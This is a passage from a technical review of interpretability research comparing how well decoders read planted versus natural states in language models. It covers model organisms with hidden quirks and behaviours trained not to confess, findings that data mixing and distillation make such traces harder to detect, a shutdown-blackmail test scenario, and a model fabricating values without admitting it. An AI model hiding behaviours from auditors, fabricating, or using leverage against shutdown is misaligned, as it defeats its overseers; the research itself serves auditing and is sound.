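P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The fine-tuned model's activation therefore returns to its original value along δ̄ and is otherwise unchanged. If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss (the error in predicting the next token) on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text.

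The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models that Minder and colleagues tested. On ordinary web text it fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as the account predicts. For Gemma it rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced the activation along an arbitrary direction taken from the model's own activations. They think fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that restoring the original values along any direction disrupted it. The test therefore supports the full account in Qwen and Llama, but only the prediction about fine-tuning data in Gemma.

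Cloud and Slocum (2025) had described the same problem two months earlier in *Narrow finetuning is different*, and called it salience. They argue that training on narrow data can make a model overrepresent the concepts in that data, even in contexts where they would not normally come up. Slocum had been implanting false facts in models to build test cases for auditors, and found the facts so prominent that the tests were too easy. In an informal logit lens analysis, Minder and Dumas found the false facts in the activations even before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum later mixed generic text into the training data, the new models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less salient.

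A simplified calculation shows why a little unrelated text could have a large effect. Suppose a constant shift of size b lowers the loss on an average on-topic example by gb − cb²/2, where g is the initial benefit and c sets how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose it also raises the loss on an average unrelated example by kb²/2. With r unrelated examples for each on-topic one, the total loss is lowest at

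b = g / (c + rk)

With no unrelated text, the shift b is g/c. If k is ten times c, an illustrative ratio, then one unrelated example for every ten on-topic ones halves the shift, and two for every on-topic example reduce it by about 95 per cent. The calculation ignores the possibility that the model learns to represent cakes only when the text is about cakes. Unrelated examples favor this solution because it keeps the benefit and avoids the penalty on unrelated text.

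Minder and colleagues ran this experiment on false-fact models. They kept 40,000 on-topic documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even 4,000 samples, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, weakened the traces considerably. At 1 to 1, the agents' average grade was no longer above 2 in any setting, and at 1 to 2, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. In the Llama model, the traces were gone at 1 to 0.1, but the model also believed the false facts less. Belief fell much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the traces and the belief.

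Commercial models may also have constant traces. Cloud and Slocum note that post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant) is probably much narrower than pretraining for these models, and that some companies train and deploy models on narrow data. They also suggest that a tendency to scheme might be salient even in unrelated contexts. If so, organisms with a constant trace would resemble the models that auditors most want to catch. One commenter on their post also argued that every training method except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that leading models have the same salience problems. Minder and colleagues found that chat training leaves little or no trace, which is evidence against the strong version of that claim, though they looked only for a constant shift in the first few tokens.

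### The same behaviour, installed seven ways

If fine-tuned secrets are readable because of how researchers install them, changing the method should change how readable they are, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this with 61 model organisms built from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in conversations about the military.

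They trained each organism on one of three types of data: conversations that demonstrated the quirk, invented documents, such as news articles, that conveyed it indirectly, or pairs of answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model sees two answers to the same prompt and learns to favour one. For each type, they trained one version on quirk data alone and another on quirk data plus an equal amount of unrelated data. They applied all six methods to a finished model.

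The seventh method put the quirk into the model's original training. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the team could repeat its DPO stage, altering or adding less than 2.5 per cent of about 378,000 preference pairs to favour the quirk. This is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident, from a slight slant in a large and varied dataset.

To control for behaviour, the team then measured how often each organism showed its quirk on 435 held-out prompts about the relevant topic, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of a quirk showed it at roughly the same rate. Nearly all ended within six percentage points of the version that had the quirk in its original training. In the OLMo organisms, the baking errors appeared in roughly 30 per cent of answers, the Italian preference in about 12 per cent and the submarines in about 75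 per cent. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14 per cent of answers on average.

For the oracle test, the team took activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked an activation oracle to describe them. A language model that didn't know the quirk then tried to guess it from the descriptions. The team also tried steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a related method that corrects for changes in how the model represents information across layers.

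Readability varied widely among organisms that behaved alike. The organisms with the quirk in their original training had essentially the lowest or second-lowest scores for both oracles and steering, for every quirk in both models. The logit lens was less consistent and scored comparatively well on the OLMo version with the Italian preference. The other six methods of producing organisms had no stable order. A method could produce a readable organism for one quirk and an obscure one for another, and the ranking sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma.

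The source of the data also mattered. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the submarine organisms on fully synthetic examples instead of rewritten existing ones, the new organisms behaved the same but were generally harder to read. Chance seems to explain little of this, since shuffling the order of the training data changed the scores much less than changing the method did. However, the team had the resources to check this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to read in most versions.

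The largest drop came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The team trained a fresh model on each organism's answers, then adjusted this student until it showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa, because a model can pass on traits through hidden signals to a student that comes from the same original model. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3 per cent of cases for the students, against 41.1 per cent for organisms trained directly. Accuracy was lower for the students on every quirk in both models.

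| Model that the oracle examined | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Organisms trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained by DPO | 5.6% |
| Organisms with the quirk in their original training | 10.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained model organisms are easy to read partly because the unnatural style of their training data leaves its own trace. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in the teacher's ordinary writing. They did not test this explanation. Distillation also doesn't erase the effect of how the teacher was trained, since students of differently trained teachers differed in how readable they were.

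The evidence is limited because models with a billion parameters are probably too small for sophisticated behaviour such as deception, and a fondness for submarines is a stand-in for the behaviours that worry auditors. The matching is also imperfect, because two organisms that show a quirk equally often on one set of prompts can still differ on others. Quirks that appeared more often were easier to read, but the team didn't train the same quirk at several strengths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a quirk's strength from the effect of its subject.

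### Two results on mixing

Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data reliably weakens the traces, but Szablewski and colleagues, who ran different experiments, found that it often doesn't. Across eight comparisons with OLMo organisms, mixing substantially lowered oracle accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and left it about the same in four.

| | Minder and colleagues | Szablewski and colleagues |
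|---|---|---|
| What the models learned | False facts, from documents | False facts, a food preference and a fixation, by several methods |
| Unrelated examples per on-topic example | 0.1 to 2 | 1 |
| What stayed fixed | The number of on-topic documents | How often the model shows the quirk |
| Main readout | Patchscopes, steering and an agent | Activation oracles |
| Effect of mixing | Traces weaken from 0.1 upwards | Two down, two up, four about the same |

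Some of the disagreement could come from what each team holds fixed. If mixing weakens a quirk as well as its trace, a team that keeps behaviour constant has to train harder to restore the quirk, and may restore the trace too. For the cake quirk in OLMo, the DPO version with mixing was trained on about 6,750 on-topic pairs, against 2,688 without. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because in other cases the mixed and unmixed versions used similar numbers of on-topic examples, and Minder and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma models lost much of their trace while keeping most of their belief.

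The amount of training may matter too. Minder and colleagues started from 40,000 documents on a single subject, whereas Szablewski and colleagues often used a few thousand examples and sometimes a few hundred. A model trained on a smaller amount of narrow data may have a smaller constant shift for mixing to remove. The readouts also differ. Where the logit lens gave a usable signal, Szablewski and colleagues saw a moderate tendency for mixed organisms to be harder to read, which agrees with Minder and colleagues. An oracle may pick up traces that a list of favoured words misses.

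Mixing therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic test. Cywiński and colleagues made their Taboo models much harder to read by adding unrelated chat, but that result covers only one kind of secret in one model.

### Larger models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found large differences between training methods in a much bigger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with hidden behaviours closer to the ones auditors worry about. They trained 56 organisms, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to Russia's interests and flattery of the user. Half learned from conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from documents that described it. The team then used one of two methods to train each organism not to confess its behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each organism with various tools and submitted ten guesses about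 its behaviour.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 per cent of runs with the easiest organisms, which had learned from documents, and 22.2 per cent with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and undergone a stronger form of training against confession. These averages include tools that only send prompts, so they measure how easy a model is to audit in general, not how easy its activations are to read.

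With the milder training against confession, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the agent's success on document-trained organisms from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained organisms they made almost no difference, and success was about 34 per cent either way. In one document-trained organism that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle and in 1 of 16 without one.

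Training on documents may leave more readable traces than training on conversations because documents state the behaviour outright, while conversations only show it. This may not be a general rule, since Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent ranking of the two in smaller models. Unlike Szablewski and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly their organisms showed the trained behaviour, so some of the differences could come from stronger or weaker quirks. They also caution that all of their organisms are narrow fine-tunes, and that a behaviour that emerged more diffusely in training might be harder to find.

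### In the weights but not in the activation

Minder et al. and Szablewski et al. read activations on text unrelated to the secret, because an auditor wouldn't know which subject to ask about. A low score on such text may reflect missing information rather than a failure of the oracle. An organism may store a preference for Italian food in its weights but use it only when someone asks about dinner. If an oracle reads its activations on a request for a bedtime story and doesn't mention Italy, that answer may be correct, because the activations contain nothing about Italy. Narrow fine-tuning can make the preference appear in those activations too, which gives the oracle something to find.

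A side experiment by Szablewski and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They compared twelve Gemma organisms, each with its original model, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separately labelled features. On unrelated prompts, only one organism gave a signal clearly above the noise. On prompts about the military that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine organisms did. But even on prompts about food, only one of the seven food organisms rose above the noise, and on only one of two measures. Relevant context can therefore help a great deal, but some quirks stay hard to read even with it.

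Investigators can also compare a model that has a planted secret with the original model, an advantage that most natural states don't offer. Szablewski and colleagues found that oracles and the logit lens generally did better on the differences between the organism's activations and the original model's than on the organism's activations alone. For the Italian preference, oracle accuracy varied greatly between training methods on the differences but hardly at all on the organism's activations alone, so part of what distinguishes these organisms is detectable only by comparison with the original model. An investigator can sometimes compare a new model with an earlier version of itself. But if the question is what the model has concluded about its current user, both versions may well have drawn the same conclusion, and subtracting one's activations from the other's would remove it.

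## Are planted states easier because they correspond to single words?

Most traces that researchers have read out of fine-tuned models were single words, such as "cat", "stocks" or the secret in a game of Taboo. The concepts that researchers inject are usually single words too. A state that corresponds to a single word may be easy to put into text because the model already has an activation direction that makes it output that word.

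### The direction that makes a model say a word

A language model picks its next token by comparing the last layer's activation with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Token t gets the score

score(t) = u_t · h / r

where u_t is the token's stored vector, h is the activation and r is a scaling factor that is the same for every token. The logit lens applies this formula to activations from earlier layers. If an experimenter adds αmv to h, the top of the fraction rises by αm(u_t · v). A planted vector that points partly along the stored vector for "bread" therefore moves "bread" up the list, while one that points along no word in particular leaves the list much as it was.

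Taboo secrets suit the logit lens well. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* took its 20 secrets from a list of 1,000 common English nouns, using only single-token nouns. The researchers applied the logit lens to layer 32 of these first Taboo models while each model gave ten replies. For 75 per cent of the models, the five highest-scoring words included the secret in at least one reply. A sparse autoencoder did so for 55 per cent, and the researchers suggest that the logit lens may have done better because it naturally suits single-token secrets. They recommend harder tests with secrets of several tokens, abstract concepts or hidden objectives. The secrets were also easy to guess from the text. A second language model that read only the hints guessed the word at least once for 95 per cent of the models.

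*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a readout that needs no decoder. The researchers took 21 Taboo models, sorted their activations at the start of each reply into regions, and kept only the regions that the original model's activations never entered. In 17 models, the secret word was among the four vocabulary tokens whose vectors lay closest in direction to the centre of one of these regions, and in 12 of those it was the closest. This is easier than reading one activation, because the method pools 500 transcripts per model and a model may have several regions to match against. But it shows that the planted state points towards the word itself.

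*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) measured how much of a concept vector lies along such directions. It used the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a change in the activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token at that point or later. The paper took the kind of concept vector Lindsey injected and split it into a part that 16 token directions could express and a remainder. The word-aligned part typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

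They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another, using either the word-aligned parts of the two concept vectors or the remainders, scaled to the same size. Swapping the word-aligned parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders.

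So a model's ability to report a concept depends mostly on a small, word-aligned part of the vector. If other models' concept vectors split in the same way, that part would be about 3 per cent of the activation's squared length at α = 1, where the injected vector makes up half of the activation. A natural state could be just as large but have almost no word-aligned part, in which case its strength alone would be a poor guide to how easily the model could report it.

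Sonnet 4.5 was reporting on its own state in this experiment, whereas a decoder receives the whole activation and could learn to read the other 93 per cent. But oracles and NLAs begin as copies of the target model. If the copy responds to a direction as the target does, a word-aligned state makes it more likely to produce the right word even before training, and training has to teach it everything else.

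### Noticing a concept and naming it

Experiments in which models report injected concepts test two abilities at once: detecting that something was injected and naming it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues point out that naming may need no special ability. If researchers add a "bread" direction in a late layer, the model will unsurprisingly output "bread". To measure naming separately, they started Gemma3-27B's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, and let the model finish the sentence. The model named the concept correctly more often as they moved the injection to later layers, nearer the output, while detection peaked in the middle layers. They also reset the "gate" features, which push the model towards answering "No", to their levels without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent, but correct naming fell only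 from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

Closeness to a word predicts detection only weakly. The rank correlation between detection and how strongly each concept vector favours the concept's own name was 0.37. It fell to 0.09 when the measure was the vector's best match among all vocabulary tokens. Rotating the undetected vectors towards the nearest word did not help the model detect them. These tests leave out 81 of the 500 concepts because they have no single token. They also measure detection, whereas a decoder's task is closer to naming, where a direct readout can help more.

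The concepts Gemma detected best tended to be concrete and vivid, such as garlic and thunderstorms. It never detected irony, karma or skepticism, but it also never detected pillows or silk. With irony injected, Gemma denied noticing anything but described feeling like "a character in a philosophical joke". The concept had affected the answer, but a test that checks only for the word "irony" would count this as a miss.

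Lederman and Mahowald found that larger models were much worse at naming a planted concept than at detecting one. At the best layer for naming, Qwen3-235B gave the right concept on 13.9 per cent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 12.9 per cent, well below their best detection rates. The right answer was usually a single common English noun.

Qwen named a wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and in 74.8 per cent of them it named "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. The word is not especially frequent in English, making up 0.003 per cent of the words in a collection of film and television subtitles. But it is a typical word for Qwen, which gives it a probability of 97 per cent when the prompt is "Name a word".

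Even without the apples, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts, averaging 4.06 against 3.70 on a five-point scale, and they were also more pleasant words. Llama's wrong guesses were more concrete, more pleasant and more frequent than the injected concepts. The wrong guesses were unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. They came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct names came after about 43 words in one setting. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was in the later layers.

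Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content, and produce the right word only because the injection keeps pushing them towards it as they write. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence against this. After the injection had stopped, their model still held information that distinguished the injected concept from others on a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can persist even if the model doesn't use it for its report.

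Decoders are also language models, so they may guess some words more often than others whatever the activation contains. This shouldn't raise their Taboo scores much. Three guesses drawn evenly from 1,000 nouns would include the secret 0.3 per cent of the time, and the advantage grows only if the secrets are words that the decoder often guesses. The bias is more likely to hurt on abstract or unusual states, which a decoder might replace with a common concrete noun. Researchers can check for it by running the decoder on activations with no planted state and counting the words it produces. Macar and colleagues found an example in Gemma, which reliably reported apples when the prompt called the test "Trial 30".

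### Concepts with more than one token

Many concepts have names longer than one token. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. It can't show "black hole" because it has one direction per token, and adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would give the same result as for "hole black".

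Concept Lens, a method from Gong and colleagues, takes high-ranking tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each into a phrase, with the original text in its context. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt, records the resulting activations, and scores how closely their direction matches that of the activation under study.

They tested it on 2,400 prompts that each require an unstated phrase, using five models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6 per cent of prompts with the Jacobian lens and 54.5 per cent with a variant that works better on early layers. A method that compares the activation with a fixed list of phrases scored 21.7 per cent, largely because its list contained only about a quarter of the right answers.

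When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. The activations usually held enough information to recognise the phrase, and the hard part was generating it as a candidate. A single-word state avoids this difficulty because the vocabulary already lists every candidate.

The team also took 500 single-token words, such as "airport", and split each into two tokens, "air" and "port". They derived a direction from each pair of tokens and compared it with the directions that the lens gives for all 500 whole words. In 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, the closest match was the direction for the original word. The model therefore seems to represent a concept in much the same way however many tokens its name has, though the number seems to matter a lot for a readout that can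 only list tokens.

The main test lets the model see the source text while it proposes phrases, so the text itself can supply some of the answers. Given the correct first token, the model completed the phrase from the text 89.9 per cent of the time. Gong and colleagues also caution that the models may not represent the intended phrase at all, which is the usual problem with natural states.

### States with no ready word

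Some states have no word or phrase that names them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. One test text had lines of up to 50 characters, and the last line stopped after 42, at "also called". The word "tin" would fit next, but "aluminum" would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new one.

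The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of their variance. Each count is a position on this curve, and neighbouring counts have very similar activations. When the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, within those six dimensions, the model changed its decision about the line break. A correct description of the state would be something like "about 42 characters into a line of at most 50". The "about" is needed because the researchers' probes for the count were typically off by about five characters.

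The Jacobian lens shows that a model can use such a count without putting it into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage with three different tasks, then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers among the lens's top words | Result | Result after the swap |
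|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Give the length of the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Results on eleven passages followed the same pattern. The model uses the count in every case, but the count takes a word-like form only when the model must report it or reason with it. Tests that plant a state by asking a model to hold a secret and give hints about it are the kind of task that brings out this form. A state that the model uses only in passing may have no such form, even when the model depends on it.

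None of the decoder tests described so far involves reporting a count. Such a test could also easily read the wrong layer. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve in the first two layers, and later layers turn the count into an estimate of the space remaining. Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA reads a much later layer.

A single word also can't capture graded uncertainty. If a model half believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a correct description has to give the alternatives and their rough weights. In the line-break model, the position on the curve gives the estimate, and the length of the activation's component in those six dimensions indicates how confident the model is. A decoder that reported only the estimate would omit the confidence. A list of words sometimes conveys uncertainty better than a sentence. When Sonnet 4.5 silently counted the characters in a 40-character line,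 the lens showed "forty" alongside 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

But some uncertainty disappears before a decoder would read it. The Anthropic researchers gave the model a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. Uncertainty about an answer may behave differently from uncertainty about an input word. The decoder tests described above score words, topics and yes-or-no answers, so they don't show whether a description conveys the right degree of confidence.

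A plan can be as simple as one word. When Sonnet 4.5 had to rhyme with "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the line ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the model had also changed an earlier word to suit the new ending.

A plan with several steps is harder to read from single words. In one safety test, an AI assistant finds emails about an executive's affair and then learns that the same executive is about to shut it down. The lens showed "leverage" at the emails, "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown notice, and "leverage", "threatening" and "solution" just before the reply. These words could come from a model planning blackmail or from one considering it and ruling it out. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs across six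 versions of the scenario. A correct description would have to include the goal, the steps, and whether the model had settled on them. None of the decoder tests above scores descriptions of plans on these points.

Relations between concepts raise a smaller version of the same difficulty. "The manager deceived the user" and "the user deceived the manager" contain the same words, so a list of active words can't tell them apart. Bazzani and Mossing tested a decoder on a relation, the one between a misleading hint and the wrong answer. Concept Lens also gives a suggestive example. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle, one consistent and one containing a contradiction. The readout was "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the other.

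### Decoders write sentences

Oracles and NLAs aren't limited to single words, so they may be able to describe a state that has no name. The Anthropic researchers found that about 25 token directions are active at a time in Sonnet 4.5 and together account for at most 10 per cent of the activation's variance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs, by contrast, recover well over half of the variance from the texts they write. The models and exact measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the texts convey much that a list of the model's active words would leave out.

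But a text can help the reconstructor without describing the state, because the reconstructor is itself a language model. If the verbalizer quotes the last line of a passage, the reconstructor may be able to infer the line's length and restore the count to the activation, even though the text contains no number. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a human reader could learn the count from the description. The same group at Anthropic expects free-text decoders to express phrases and relations that the Jacobian lens can't, but warns that they are more likely to produce claims with no basis in the activations.

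A direct test would compare a state close to a word with a state far from any word, at the same strength and in the same layer. Gurnee and colleagues' intervention already provides the second kind. They replaced the activation for 42 characters with the one for 62, which planted a state with a known description, and the change in the line break confirms that the model uses it. Researchers could then ask a decoder how far along the line the text is. They couldn't make the count easier to read by increasing its strength, as they can with "bread", because a larger step in the same direction would leave the curve and no longer represent a count. But they could inject "bread" at the count's natural size and see whether the decoder still found it more often than the count.

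## How does one decoder score on both kinds of state?

Few experiments test one decoder on both planted and natural states. Bazzani and Mossing ran two tests on planted states and six on natural ones, all with the same NLAs for Qwen3-8B, so different decoders can't explain differences in the results.

Their training method is close to the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude. For the warm start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the text before five positions in each of 100,000 web documents and, for each position, listed the two or three features most useful for predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning then ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the verbalizer wrote eight descriptions of up to 150 tokens for each of 256 activations, which over all rounds made about a million descriptions of 128,000 activations. The researchers trained each version of the NLA three times with different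 random seeds.

### Eight tests

The Taboo test gives each of the 20 models 100 prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the NLA's description of the activation at the start of each reply and makes three guesses at the secret word. A guess counts as correct even if it differs from the secret word in capitalization or in an ending such as -s or -ing.

The injection test puts each of the 58 concepts into 48 educational web pages at α = 1, and Sonnet 4.6 judges whether the NLA's description is noticeably about the concept. Synonyms count, but a single incidental use of the word in another sense doesn't.

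Three of the natural tests concern things a model might infer about an author. One uses 901 blog posts by writers in three age groups, another uses 996 prose excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and the third uses 849 essays by writers from nine first-language groups. The NLA describes activations at four to eight random positions in each document. Opus reads the descriptions and divides credit among the possible answers.

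The hint test is about why the model answered as it did. Qwen3-8B answers a question five times with a misleading hint and five times without. Bazzani and Mossing call an item "influenced" if the model chooses the hinted answer with the hint but answers correctly without it, and "not influenced" if the model gives the same wrong answer either way. They drop items on which fewer than four of the five answers agree, which leaves 438 items of each type, matched for difficulty. In both groups the model has seen a hint and answered wrongly, so a description that mentions only the hint and the mistake doesn't distinguish the two. Opus reads the description of one activation, along with 48 labelled examples, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced the answer.

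For the fabrication test, the researchers wrote 62 agent tasks, such as looking up an identifier or retrieving a citation, that each lack some necessary information. They kept the episodes in which Qwen reliably invented the missing value and didn't admit it. The NLA describes activations around the invented value, and Opus rates from 0 to 10 how clearly each description indicates a fabrication.

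The last test uses 4,913 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Qwen has to answer without writing out any reasoning, so whatever method it uses stays in its activations. The NLA reads the activation at the colon of "Answer:", just before the answer, and writes five descriptions. Opus sees the problem, the correct answer and Qwen's answer, and judges whether a description gives a plausible account of how Qwen solved it. Opus can't check whether the account is correct, because nobody knows which method Qwen used. An NLA could therefore pass by naming the textbook method when Qwen had taken a shortcut.

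| Test | Kind of state | How it is scored | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Planted | Descriptions that lead to the secret word in three guesses | About 0% |
| Injected concept | Planted | Descriptions noticeably about the concept | About 0% |
| Author's age | Natural | Accuracy over three groups | 33% |
| Historical period | Natural | Accuracy over three periods | 33% |
| First language | Natural | Accuracy over nine languages | 11% |
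| Hint influence | Natural | AUROC | 0.5 |
| Fabrication | Natural | Descriptions rated 7 or higher | About 1% |
| MATH | Natural | Problems with at least one plausible description in five | Unknown |

### Why the scores can't be subtracted

Subtracting the natural scores from the planted ones would not measure the advantage of planting, because the tests have different units. AUROC, for example, is the probability that Opus gives a randomly chosen influenced item a higher estimate than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one. An AUROC of 0.6 is a weak result, whereas naming the secret word in 60 per cent of Taboo trials would be a strong one.

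Correcting for guessing helps only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an NLA scores 60 per cent on Taboo and 50 per cent on historical period. The usual correction is

(score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

The correction leaves the Taboo score at about 60 per cent and lowers the historical period score to 25 per cent, which widens the gap from 10 points to 35. It also assumes that a perfect decoder would score 100 per cent, which nobody can establish here. If the secret word is present in the activation for only half of a Taboo model's replies, a perfect decoder would score about 50 per cent.

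The number of attempts matters too. If each description of a MATH problem had an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, five descriptions would give

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67

or 67 per cent, more than three times the rate for a single description.

The form of the question can also make a planted test easier. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested an NLA for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on vectors for 334 text concepts. The judge saw eight descriptions of each vector, chose the concept from ten candidates, and was right 92.8 per cent of the time. The decoder received the concept vector on its own, with no other activation competing with it, and the judge only had to pick the best match from a short list. Bazzani and Mossing's injection test has neither advantage, so a lower score on it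 wouldn't show that their NLA was worse.

It is safer to compare how the scores change when the same NLA gets more training or a different input.

### More training

All of Bazzani and Mossing's scores rise early in training. After that, the planted scores keep rising for most of the run, while the MATH and historical period scores decline.

This is a problem even for the modest claim that a decoder with a better score on planted states will also do better on natural ones. If we treat each saved stage of training as a separate decoder, the claim holds between the start of training and an early stage, because all the scores improve. Between an early stage and a late one, it fails for two tasks. A researcher who used Taboo to decide when to stop training would choose a late version and lose accuracy on MATH and historical period.

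The Claude NLAs gave a more encouraging result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores on all five of their tests of information in activations improved over training in three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. The researchers also knew the answers to these tests from the way they built them, and none of the tests is a direct counterpart of MATH or historical period. So the two studies don't contradict each other, but the Claude result doesn't show that more training helps in general.

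The decline might come from worse writing rather than from less information in the later descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got steadily worse during training, which they attribute to the lack of an explicit reward for writing well. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated their recipe on three open models and found that the explanations became more useful for prediction while false claims about the context and writing defects both increased. A garbled paragraph can still pass the Taboo test if it contains "ship", but a garbled account of a solution method is likely to fail MATH. If bad writing is the cause, having a language model tidy up the late descriptions might recover part of the loss. This explanation is only a guess for the historical period results, because Opus needs just a few clues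 to the date.

### Averaging over more tokens

Transcripts of agents at work can be very long, and describing every activation in one takes a lot of compute. Averaging the activations over a window of neighbouring tokens and having the NLA describe the average takes less. Bazzani and Mossing found that wider windows make the Taboo secret harder to recover. For fabrication, wider windows help until the window is longer than the invented value.

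A simple calculation gives both results. Suppose a state adds the same vector, of length a, at k neighbouring tokens, and the rest of the activation varies from token to token with typical length s. Averaging over w tokens shrinks the varying part to s/√w, just as averaging over texts did for the fine-tuned models, and leaves the state at full length while the window fits inside the k tokens:

ratio = (a/s) · √w, for w up to k

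Once the window is wider than that, the extra tokens dilute the state:

ratio = (a/s) · k/√w, for w above k

The table gives the ratio relative to reading a single token.

| Window width | State on 1 token | State on 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

Real gains would be smaller, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and style that averaging doesn't remove. Bazzani and Mossing also centre the fabrication windows on the second-to-last token of the invented value, so the windows reach the edge of that value sooner than the table suggests.

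The Taboo secret falls between the two columns. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers to twelve Taboo models, made by training four base models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". Depending on the model, the secret appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27 per cent of positions, while a word belonging to a different Taboo model appeared at no more than 2.8 per cent. The secret is therefore readable at a substantial minority of tokens, and averaging one of the best positions with others mostly adds worse ones.

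These results depend less on whether a state was planted than on how many tokens it covers. A concept injected at every token is also planted, and by the same calculation averaging should make it easier to find. Using one kind of planted state to choose the settings for everything is therefore risky. A researcher who tuned the window width on Taboo would read single tokens and miss fabrications that a somewhat wider window would reveal.

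### Three reasons a score might not improve

Bazzani and Mossing also built better NLAs. One version takes activations from several layers, another combines information from earlier positions, and a third gets extra training against false claims. Several scores improved, but those for hint influence and author's age did not.

Their three possible reasons for such failures each suggest a different remedy. If the activation lacks the information, as they suspect for author's age, no decoder can help. A model can predict the next word of a blog post fairly well from the topic and style, and may never need to represent whether the writer is 19 or 25. A probe trained on posts with known ages could help check this. If it also failed, the information would probably be missing, or at least in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

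Hint influence may be missing for a different reason. The model can answer without working out what it would have said if there were no hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood audited two NLAs and found that they mention an influence on the model but don't report whether it changed the outcome.

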